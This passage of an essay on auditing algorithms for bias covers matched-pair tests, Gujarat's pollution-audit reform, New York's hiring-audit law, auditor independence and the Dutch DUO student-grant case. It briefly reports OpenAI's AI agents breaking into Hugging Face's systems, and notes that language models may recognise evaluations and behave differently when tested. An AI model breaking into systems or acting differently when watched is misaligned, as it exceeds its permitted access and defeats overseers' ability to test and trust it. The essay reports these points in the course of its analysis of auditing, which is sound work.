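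The most modest approach is to measure only whether a system treats matched cases equally. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, designed such a protocol for testing language models in Iraq, though they have not yet run it on any model. It adapts the paired test to groups such as regions and religious communities. A tester might ask a model to describe a job applicant from Basra and an otherwise identical one from Nineveh, then compare the depth and tone of the two descriptions. Other pairs test whether a model refuses a question about one community but answers it about another.

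Qistas does not test whether an answer to a contested question is true. It also leaves out some subjects. To test for religious stereotypes, for example, the designers would have had to write a sectarian stereotype into the test and name it as the expected error. These omissions make the protocol easier for opposing sides to accept, but they leave some of the most serious accusations untested.

Deciding what counts as a matched pair also requires value judgments. When the two designers reviewed the same draft questions, one of them thought that naming a sect could change whether a request was legitimate. They also had to decide which names for historical events were neutral. They accepted the United Nations' wording for the 1990 invasion of Kuwait but not for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Iraqis dispute that wording. That seems sensible for a test of how models treat Iraqis, but testers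 in another country might decide differently.

For chatbots, the investigator must also choose what should be equal across users. Suppose a model flatters conservatives and progressives equally but gives them different answers to the same question. It would pass a matched test that compares how much it flatters each group, but fail one that compares its answers.

The same difficulty arises with COMPAS, which uses more than 100 factors but not race. Two defendants who match on every factor get the same score, whatever their race. But when ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Whether COMPAS treats matched defendants equally therefore depends on which factors the investigator thinks they should match on.

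## Who should choose and pay the investigators, and may they have prior views?

In most audits of algorithms, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor who makes these judgments about measures and matching. Pymetrics and Upstart accepted contracts that limited their influence, but we can't infer from two willing companies how auditors behave when the client has more control. The best evidence on that comes from factories in India.

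### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The High Court, which created the system, tried to keep the auditors honest. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and it could lose the right to audit if it filed a false report.

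These safeguards did very little. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly picked 233 of the 473 plants in two industrial regions and changed four things about how those plants were audited. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, which the researchers call back-checking. In the second year, auditors whose readings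 came closest to the engineers' earned more, and the least accurate earned less. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while the engineers reported that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

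Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Plants under the reform also polluted less than those under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out if they exceeded the limit. The dirtiest plants improved the most.

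Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could check whether the reform had simply attracted better auditors. Comparing each firm with itself, they found it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which also took account of the engineers' readings, found a less precise effect in the same direction. So how a firm got its work and pay probably mattered more than how honest its staff were.

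Nobody can tell which of the four changes was responsible, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. Even if a pool pays the auditors, a lenient auditor will still get more work if plants choose who audits them. And a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But all the auditors became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the time could explain the jump.

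In a companion report, Duflo and colleagues describe a parallel experiment in which retired officials increased government inspections at some plants from about two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution. The audit reform therefore probably did more than make plant managers feel watched.

A second engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, but a bias audit also requires a judgment about which standard applies. A back-check could catch an auditor who miscounted the women a hiring screen rejected or left out inconvenient applicants, but it could not show that the auditor should have examined the penalty for employment gaps. Random assignment and pooled pay might help with that, since an auditor with no client to please has less reason to choose an easy question.

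### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one. Employers arrange their own audits, sometimes through the vendor that sells them the software. But the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an "independent auditor", which it defines as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool doesn't qualify. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

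| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The employer or vendor |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The employer or vendor |
| Who sets the fee? | The plant and auditor | The researchers | The client and auditor |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Nobody, as a rule | Outside engineers, for a random 20% | Nobody, as a rule |

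The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, or no paid auditor would qualify. The ban on working for the vendor covers only the period of the audit, so someone could leave the vendor and immediately start auditing its tool, provided they had never worked on it. The law also doesn't require auditors to have any expertise. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* points out that, in theory, anyone without a forbidden connection can claim to be an auditor.

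However, an employer in New York has less reason than a factory in Gujarat to want a false report, because the law sets no pass mark. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's 0.8. The audit still meets the requirements, so the employer could keep using the tool under this law, though it might well face a discrimination claim under another.

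Employers can avoid embarrassment more easily by publishing nothing. For *Null Compliance*, students searched for employers' audits, spending up to half an hour on each employer. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had jobs open in the city at the time. The students found audits for 14 of those 267, or about 5%. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated tools. Many may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover their tools. Published audits can also disappear, because some employers and auditors replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

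In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software complaints, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place, DLA Piper reported. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they checked the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

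The gap between one problem and 17 looks similar to the gap between Gujarat's auditors and engineers. But the New York officials who missed the problems worked for the public and had no client to please. Investigators have one less reason to overlook bias when the operator doesn't pay them, but somebody still has to check whether they did the work.

### Who else could pay

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes rules for auditing the most advanced AI companies, lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay. A regulator could run a central pool, an industry could pay a levy, or insurers or business customers could hire the auditors. The paper recommends none of these over the others because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

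Funding investigations through a levy and assigning investigators at random seems the best choice, because it comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Operators might object that a lottery could send them someone incompetent or hostile. Letting each operator reject one or two names, with published reasons, would deal with the worst cases without letting it choose a friendly auditor. Insurers are less suitable because they want to know how much a biased system might cost them in claims, so they would have little interest in a disparity that nobody can sue over.

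Until such a system exists, the audited company will often have to pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* would at least bar audit firms from depending heavily on one client or selling consulting services alongside their audits. In other industries, concern often begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. The paper suggests that this limit may be too low for frontier AI, where there are few potential clients. Firms that audit hiring software have many more, so they should find the limit easier to meet.

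All of this applies to accusers too. If a campaign group chooses and pays an investigator who hopes to work for it again, the operator has a fair reason to doubt the result.

### What taking a side does to experts

An investigator who works for one party knows which result that party wants. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this knowledge affects professional judgment. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender's risk. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, assigning the sides at random.

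Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap varied between files and reached 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert's score above those of about 80% of the defense experts. The gaps were generally larger on a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgment than on a scale that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

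Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the gap can't have come from prosecutors picking harsh experts. In real trials, lawyers choose their experts, which would probably widen the gap. The experts also had no long relationship with a client to protect, yet believing they were on a side was enough to shift some of their scores.

This is a good reason to leave investigators as few judgement calls as possible. Rating whether a chatbot's answers sound partisan, for example, leaves far more room for favouritism than counting how many men and women pass a hiring screen.

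### The dispute over researchers' opinions

X objected to two researchers in the French case over their opinions, not their employer. The evidence on whether opinions alone distort results is much weaker.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers who had worked in 71 teams on an earlier experiment. Every team used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

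On average, teams that favoured immigration found that it slightly increased support for social programmes, while teams that opposed immigration found that it slightly reduced support. The difference was small but clearer among the more extreme results. Anti-immigration teams found a negative, statistically significant effect in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams.

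The average difference became much larger when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and other traits, enough to move a result from the 16th percentile to the 63rd. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of that difference. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number of people arriving each year. Neither measure is obviously wrong, so a reader who saw only one team's paper would have had no reason to suspect bias.

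Borjas and Breznau acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration. Some researchers may have hidden such views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. Since nobody can assign opinions at random, another difference between the teams might explain the results.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the study's numbers but concluded that the link was an artefact. They object mainly to the adjustment for disciplines, which in effect compares teams within the same category. The study's coding left four teams in categories of their own, so they had no comparison and dropped out of the estimate, along with 80 results that contradicted the supposed link. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include these teams, the link was no longer statistically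 significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper on the same data, which Breznau had co-written.

The two sides also tried many alternative models and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 and found a link in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a link in only three, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Those three were the original study's preferred model and two close variants. Neither result means much by itself, because each side decided which models were reasonable enough to include.

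Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl might be biased themselves, pointing out that they had re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile. Perhaps the critics are biased, but we can't tell from their record whether the four teams belonged in the comparison.

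The teams clearly reached very different results from the same data. The simple link between their opinions and their results is weak, and the stronger link depends on a disputed classification of disciplines. This is too little evidence to disqualify an investigator for having an opinion, but it doesn't show that opinions are harmless, because a study with nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

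Another finding does not depend on the disputed coding. Other participants rated each team's methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. On average, they rated moderate teams higher than either pro- or anti-immigration teams. Strong opinions may lead to worse methods, or, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, the raters may have preferred conventional ones.

The evidence that experts drift towards the side they work for is stronger than the evidence that their private opinions change their results. X therefore had more reason to ask about the researchers' terms of work than about their opinions of the platform. But someone who has led a campaign against a company, as David Chavalarias did against X, has publicly taken a side and would be embarrassed to find the company innocent.

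### When to exclude an investigator

The simplest rule would exclude everyone with a stake in the result or a public position on it. Judges follow a similar rule when they step aside from cases in which they have an interest. The rule works well for financial stakes, because anyone can check whether a person owns shares, and most people can invest elsewhere.

Prior opinions are harder to make rules about. People who have studied an algorithm closely have usually published something about it, and if they found a problem, the operator can call them hostile. A rule against appointing critics would exclude many of the people who know the system best and discourage researchers from reporting what they find. It would also be unfair unless it excluded people who had defended the operator.

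It makes sense to distinguish researchers who have published findings about a platform from people who have campaigned for or against it. A researcher who once measured a tilt in X's feed has shown their methods, and others can check the work. If the researcher found no tilt next time, they would lose only publicity. Someone who has urged the public to leave the platform, or has advised the company on how to defend itself, should not decide the verdict.

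Former employees raise both kinds of conflict. They may own shares, have friends at the company or bear a grudge, but they also know things that an outsider might never think to ask about. For example, a former pymetrics employee would be the most likely person to know whether anyone ever skipped the company's fairness test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between an AI company and an audit firm. A lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, but others on the team could own some if they disclosed them. The paper allows this because many experts in advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and former staff of a private company can't always sell theirs quickly. It estimates that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of such systems. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too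 many of them, someone who recently left the AI company could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit.

The lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. According to the paper, this could happen under any set of rules. The paper suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

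Excluding people with prior views or ties to the operator does more harm when the necessary skills are rare. Thousands of statisticians could compare pass rates on a hiring screen, so there is little excuse for using one who owns shares in the vendor. Far fewer people can work out what a large platform's ranking code does, and excluding every critic and former employee might leave only people who have never studied such a system. The operator could then dismiss an unwelcome finding as the work of amateurs.

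### What disclosure can and can't do

Requiring investigators to disclose their conflicts of interest has far fewer drawbacks than excluding everyone who has them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Conflicts already on the register could not be exposed halfway through a case, when the revelation would do the most damage.

Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plants all knew that the plants paid the auditors, and all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, but the false reports continued. The regulator barely used the reports because it couldn't tell which ones to believe. A reader who learns that an investigator once campaigned against X has the same difficulty, because the reader can't calculate how much to discount the finding. Disclosure is therefore most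 useful when somebody can act on it, for example by replacing the investigator or repeating the analysis.

### Mixed panels and joint work

An investigation could use people who disagree instead of looking for people without opinions. The operator and the accusers might each name one panel member, and those two would choose a third. A critic on such a panel is much less worrying, because a colleague with the opposite view sees every decision.

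Panel members who know which side picked them may start to act as its representatives. The experiment on forensic experts suggests that this can happen even when the sides are imaginary. A neutral body could reduce the risk by taking suggestions from both sides and choosing the panel itself, without telling the members who had suggested them. The panel also needs a rule for handling disagreements, or it may compromise between two positions when one of them is wrong. Publishing each member's reasons would let readers see what the members disagreed about.

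Adversarial collaboration goes further by having opponents design a single study together, agree beforehand which result would count against each side, and publish it under both names. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of views in universities, argues that the immigration study supports this approach. That support is weak because the link the argument relies on is disputed. Nobody assigned researchers to mixed teams at random, either, so the study can't show that mixing them improves the results.

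There is still a good argument for joint work, as the quarrel over that study illustrates. If the four researchers had agreed on how to classify disciplines before any of them saw the effect on the results, they would have had much less to argue about. Instead, readers must judge who is right from a paper, a comment and a reply.

However, joint work needs two willing and roughly equal partners, and a rejected job applicant has no data scientists. Established organisations can represent such people, as they did for Upstart's borrowers. A funder could also pay for experts to represent the weaker side. Agreeing on an outside monitor is probably more realistic than asking opponents to write a report together.

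### Hiding the group labels

Analysts can't favour a group if they don't know which one it is. In an investigation of the hiring screen, an assistant could replace "men" and "women" with "A" and "B" in the data at very little cost. The analysts would decide which applications to exclude, how to treat missing records and what to adjust for, and only then learn what the letters meant. Someone with strong opinions could do this work, since they wouldn't know which choices helped their side.

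The analysts may still guess which group is which. If nine in ten applicants for a nursing job belong to group A, group A is probably the women. An analyst who already believes that the screen rejects women unfairly will assume that the group with the lower pass rate is female. To prevent this, the assistant could give the analysts several copies of the data, with the labels shuffled in all but one. The analysts would settle their method without knowing which copy was real.

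Hiding labels is less useful for a social media feed or a chatbot, because a post about a politician usually reveals its politics in the first line, and an investigator who reads the ranking code will see which accounts it promotes. Hiding labels also cannot make the choice of measure neutral, because the groups' base rates can reveal which side a measure favours, as in the COMPAS dispute.

The forensic experiment suggests hiding the client as well. A university or court could commission the analysis without telling the analysts whether the operator or the accusers had asked for it. This might work for a dispute over an obscure lending model, but it would not work for X, because everyone knows what both sides want.

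In a case like that, it is better to divide the work. A critic such as Chavalarias could tell the investigators what he suspects and which tests might reveal it, and a former X engineer could explain where to look in the code. People without a public position would then run the tests and write the findings. X and its critics could point out factual errors before publication. X could still complain that its opponents had suggested the questions, even though other people had answered them.

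## How much access an investigation needs

Even if X and its critics agreed on who should run the tests, they would still have to agree on what the testers could see. Investigators usually ask to see a system's internal workings, and operators usually refuse, citing trade secrets and users' privacy. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than "direct access to source code". Casper, Kolt and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

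Operators have some reason to worry that access will expose their trade secrets. According to Cen and Alur in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, anyone who can send a system enough test inputs can in theory reconstruct it, so even black-box access can reveal secrets. But an operator can also call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing. We could more easily tell a reasonable refusal from an obstructive one if we knew how much each kind of access improves an investigation.

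### An experiment with 1,650 small classifiers

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Their auditor was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it audited other neural networks.

For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no. Each classifier received five numbers about an invented person, including one for the person's group. The researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. This produced a wide range of fairness gaps, meaning differences between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers. The simulated auditor learned to estimate the gap from 1,155 of the classifiers, and the researchers then measured its errors on 253 held back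 from training.

The auditor could send a classifier between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. At the lowest level of access, it received only the classifier's answers. The next level added the raw score behind each answer, and each level after that added one of the classifier's three hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations. The auditor's size, which represented computing power, ranged from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers.

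If a classifier's true gap was 20 percentage points and the auditor's estimate was 25, the error was 5 points. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 points. A larger auditor reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the auditor was fairly large. With 100 queries and a large auditor, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

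A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a system's answers, so an investigator can measure it from the answers alone. To compare men's and women's pass rates on the hiring screen, the investigator needs many applications and their results, and the code would add little.

The results were different when the auditor had to detect manipulation. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers and made some of the reported answers false, meaning they did not belong to the query the auditor had sent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier.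 Internals clearly mattered most in this task, probably because an operator would find it harder to fake a whole chain of calculations than a single answer. But even with full access, the average score was only about 0.7, so the auditor still made many mistakes.

These were toy systems, whereas a real hiring program may use hundreds of inputs. The simulated auditor also practised on more than a thousand similar programs whose true gaps were already known, which no real investigator could do. The charts for the fairness task show the best of 64 runs at each setting, while an investigator usually gets one. Computing power may also matter less in practice, because the simulated auditor had to learn how to estimate a gap, whereas a statistician can subtract one pass rate from the other. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't represent all audits. The reason behind the finding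 makes it believable that a program's answers matter more than its internals for measuring a gap, but the exact figures aren't a sound basis for a contract.

### The argument for looking inside

Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the result depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones will reveal a problem. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a question about one politician and answers it about another, the cause might be the model itself or a separate filter that blocks certain words.

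A model's internals are sometimes better evidence than its outputs that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can try many conversations and find no difference, but the next conversation might contain one. White-box access would let the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations represent the user's politics at all. If they don't, the model can hardly be adapting its answers to them.

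They also want "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the results of the operator's own tests. A dispute about bias may depend on these more than on the model's internals. The developer's notes might explain why the hiring screen penalises gaps in employment, and an internal test might show that the operator knew about the effect on women.

Cen, who also worked on the 2026 study, had joined Alur in defending black-box testing. They compare it to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car performs even if the tester doesn't understand every part. An inspector who only reads about how a system was built can't be sure how it behaves, because the same training data and methods can produce quite different models. They call black-box access the necessary minimum in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), though they accept that it can't reveal a developer's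 intentions.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with finding failures nobody has thought of and explaining known ones, while Goyal and colleagues' fairness task was to estimate a single number. Both think access to a system's internals helps catch manipulated answers.

They do conflict over the general rule that a more searching audit needs deeper access. For a fairness gap, Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that an investigator should trade some access for more queries. In a third task, on lies told by large language models, deeper access sometimes made the auditor perform worse. With full access and the most data, their auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned from but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, access to more of two models' internals slightly lowered its performance, perhaps because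 it had learned details specific to the original lies.

If the only question is whether two groups get different results, an accused operator could reasonably offer more queries or records instead of its code. That would not be enough if the accusers ask why the results differ, or suspect that the operator's answers are false.

### Checking that the tested system is the real one

An operator could show investigators a system that behaves better than the one its customers use. Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice holds only if investigators are testing the system in use. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare.

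Researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had supplied through a sharing programme, and critics later reported that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study of political polarisation than before it. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone. Companies update their systems constantly, and a language model may act differently in a test without being instructed to, because some models can recognise an evaluation.

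The most basic protection is for the operator to deposit a dated copy of the system when the investigation begins, and for the investigators to test that copy. They can also calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and check that the running system has the same one. This would have helped the pymetrics auditors, who had to take the company's code largely on trust.

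Logs of past versions and decisions allow a second check. The investigators could run a thousand old applications through the frozen hiring screen and compare the results with what applicants were told. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as an update, so the operator should have a chance to explain it. Users can also supply independent evidence. If volunteers' recorded feeds look nothing like the feeds that X's test version produces for them, X should have to explain why.

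Outside knowledge also helps. An auditor can collect cases whose correct answers are known, such as posts that any fair moderation system would allow. If the operator's answers stray too far from the correct ones, the auditor has a reason to suspect manipulation. But the auditor must keep the cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an operator who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided such answers exist.

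The method has two weaknesses. The auditor has to decide how many wrong answers are suspicious, and a strict limit could condemn an honest operator whose system is inaccurate. The proof also assumes that the auditor's expectations are sound. That assumption is reasonable for obvious spam, but it fails for a chatbot's political opinions, which have no agreed correct answers.

The operator and accusers can agree on the procedure in advance even if the test cases are private. They can agree on the measure in public and have a third party keep the cases sealed until the test is over. Afterwards, everyone can check whether the cases were fair.

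### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

The simulated auditor always knew which group each person belonged to. Real investigators often don't, because operators never recorded people's race, religion or origin. Applicants may decline to give this information, and companies may worry that holding it would expose them to a lawsuit. European data protection law strictly limits its use, partly to prevent discrimination, but these limits can also make discrimination hard to detect.

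Investigators have several ways to fill the gap:

- **Asking people directly** gives the best information about each person who answers, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.
- **Guessing from names and addresses** is cheap, but the errors can hide a disparity or create one.
- **Using neighbourhood statistics** avoids guessing anyone's origin, but a neighbourhood's average may be a poor guide to the particular residents the system judged.
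- **Linking records to official statistics** is more accurate, and the statistics office can return totals for groups without revealing anything about individuals.

If none of these is possible, investigators can use a program to look for clusters of people whom the system treats unusually, which doesn't require data on their origin. Investigators of a Dutch student-grant algorithm tried neighbourhood statistics, then official records, then clustering.

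### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple formula to decide whom to check for false claims. The formula gave each student a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents tended to score higher. Officials then went through the scores and chose whom to investigate with a home visit.

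In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about students DUO had accused of misusing the grant. Of the 376 students these lawyers had represented, 367 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). These figures were a good reason to investigate, but they didn't prove that the selection was biased, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO accused.

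The education minister commissioned an inquiry from the accounting firm PwC, and DUO commissioned one from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms. The minister announced both in July 2023, according to *DUO CUB*, a chronology of the case. At first, neither team had data on individual students' origins. PwC used migration statistics by postcode instead and concluded that it could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally, which was too vague to satisfy either DUO or its accusers.

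Algorithm Audit had access to the formula and DUO's selection records. It found that the formula did not use migration background directly, and it saw no sign of deliberate discrimination. But officials' own choices had added to the formula's effect. In 2014, students who lived within a kilometre of their parents had about three times the average risk score but nearly seven times the average chance of a home visit. Algorithm Audit could not yet say whether this affected students with a migration background more than others.

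The three criteria in DUO's formula had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings, so access to the formula was not the main obstacle. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias. DUO checked in 2019 whether the formula discriminated directly, but apparently not whether it did so indirectly, and nobody else had compared its effects on different groups.

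DUO then sent student records to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. In May 2024, the office returned totals by origin covering more than 300,000 students, which made the comparison possible. To protect privacy, it released figures only for groups of more than ten people.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with those who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. In 2014, the formula rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and officials selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

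Much of the disparity therefore arose after the formula had rated the students. Among those it rated as high risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select students with a non-European background. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that their instructions, which for example excluded student houses from home visits, might be responsible. Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the human selection became biased, so the cause of the largest disparity remains uncertain.

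The cause of the formula's own disparity is clearer. Students with a non-European background were more likely to be in lower vocational education and to live near their parents, and the formula treated both as signs of possible misuse. In 2014, 39% of DUO's checks found misuse, compared with 4% in a random sample, and DUO could cite this as evidence that its checks worked. But Algorithm Audit found too little evidence in two random samples, of 387 and 293 students, to justify using age or type of education, though the evidence for using some distances from the parents' home was better.

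DUO could also have defended itself as Northpointe did, by saying that its suspicions were right at least as often for the group that complained. By a rough calculation from the published totals, about 60% of home visits to students with a non-European background in 2014 ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings against these students largely to excessive checking, which would explain a larger number of findings but not a larger share of visits that led to one. Either misuse was more common among the visited students with a non-European background, or the visits were harsher on them. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse differed between the groups, and Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits for bias.

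The government did not contest the accusation. DUO's director and the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before the figures on origin arrived. Once they had, Dijkgraaf told parliament that the new research "suggests that the bias was even more pronounced than we thought" (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

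Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls DUO's checks racial discrimination and says they also discriminated by socio-economic status. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission later advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, citing DUO as an example.

Algorithm Audit also tested whether it could have found the problem without data on origin. It gave a clustering program the ages, types of education and distances from their parents of 214,599 students, and whether the formula had rated each one high risk. The program found one cluster in which 3% of students were rated high risk and another in which 53% were. Everyone in the second cluster was in vocational education, and many lived near their parents. Investigators could have used this result to decide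 where to look, but not to determine whether those students had a migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which repeats the analysis, therefore presents it as a check on the method, not a replacement for data on origin.

### Granting access without giving away secrets

Algorithm Audit read DUO's documents on DUO's own platform and lost access when the work was over. This arrangement required few resources and was safe, but it left DUO in control of what the investigators saw. Algorithm Audit said it could not tell whether it had received every relevant document, and some were no longer available after 13 years. Its finding that nobody intended to discriminate is therefore weaker than its finding of a disparity.

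Casper and colleagues describe several other ways to give investigators access. The operator could let them run tests on its computers without copying the system. Investigators could also develop their tests on a mock version, then submit them to run on the real model and data. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the operator's offices. Outsiders can examine even very sensitive sites, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality terms and face penalties for breaking them. Casper and colleagues add that an AI company's employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors are, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

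Investigators who work in a secure room may still lack the access they need for a thorough investigation. In 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Confidentiality terms should at least let investigators describe any access the operator refused.

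Operators also need a reason to grant access. Cen and Alur point out that if an auditor presumes a system is lawful until the evidence shows otherwise, the operator gains nothing by supplying evidence. Reversing the presumption would encourage disclosure, but it could also condemn an innocent company that has a real secret to protect. When an operator refuses access, a fairer rule would be to leave the question open and say publicly why. Neither the operator nor its accusers could then present the result as a finding in their favor.

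| Question | Least access that can answer it | What could still go wrong | How to grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a disparity? | The system's answers to enough queries, or records of its real decisions, with each person's group | The tested version may differ from the one in use | A restricted connection for queries, and a statistics office that returns only group totals |
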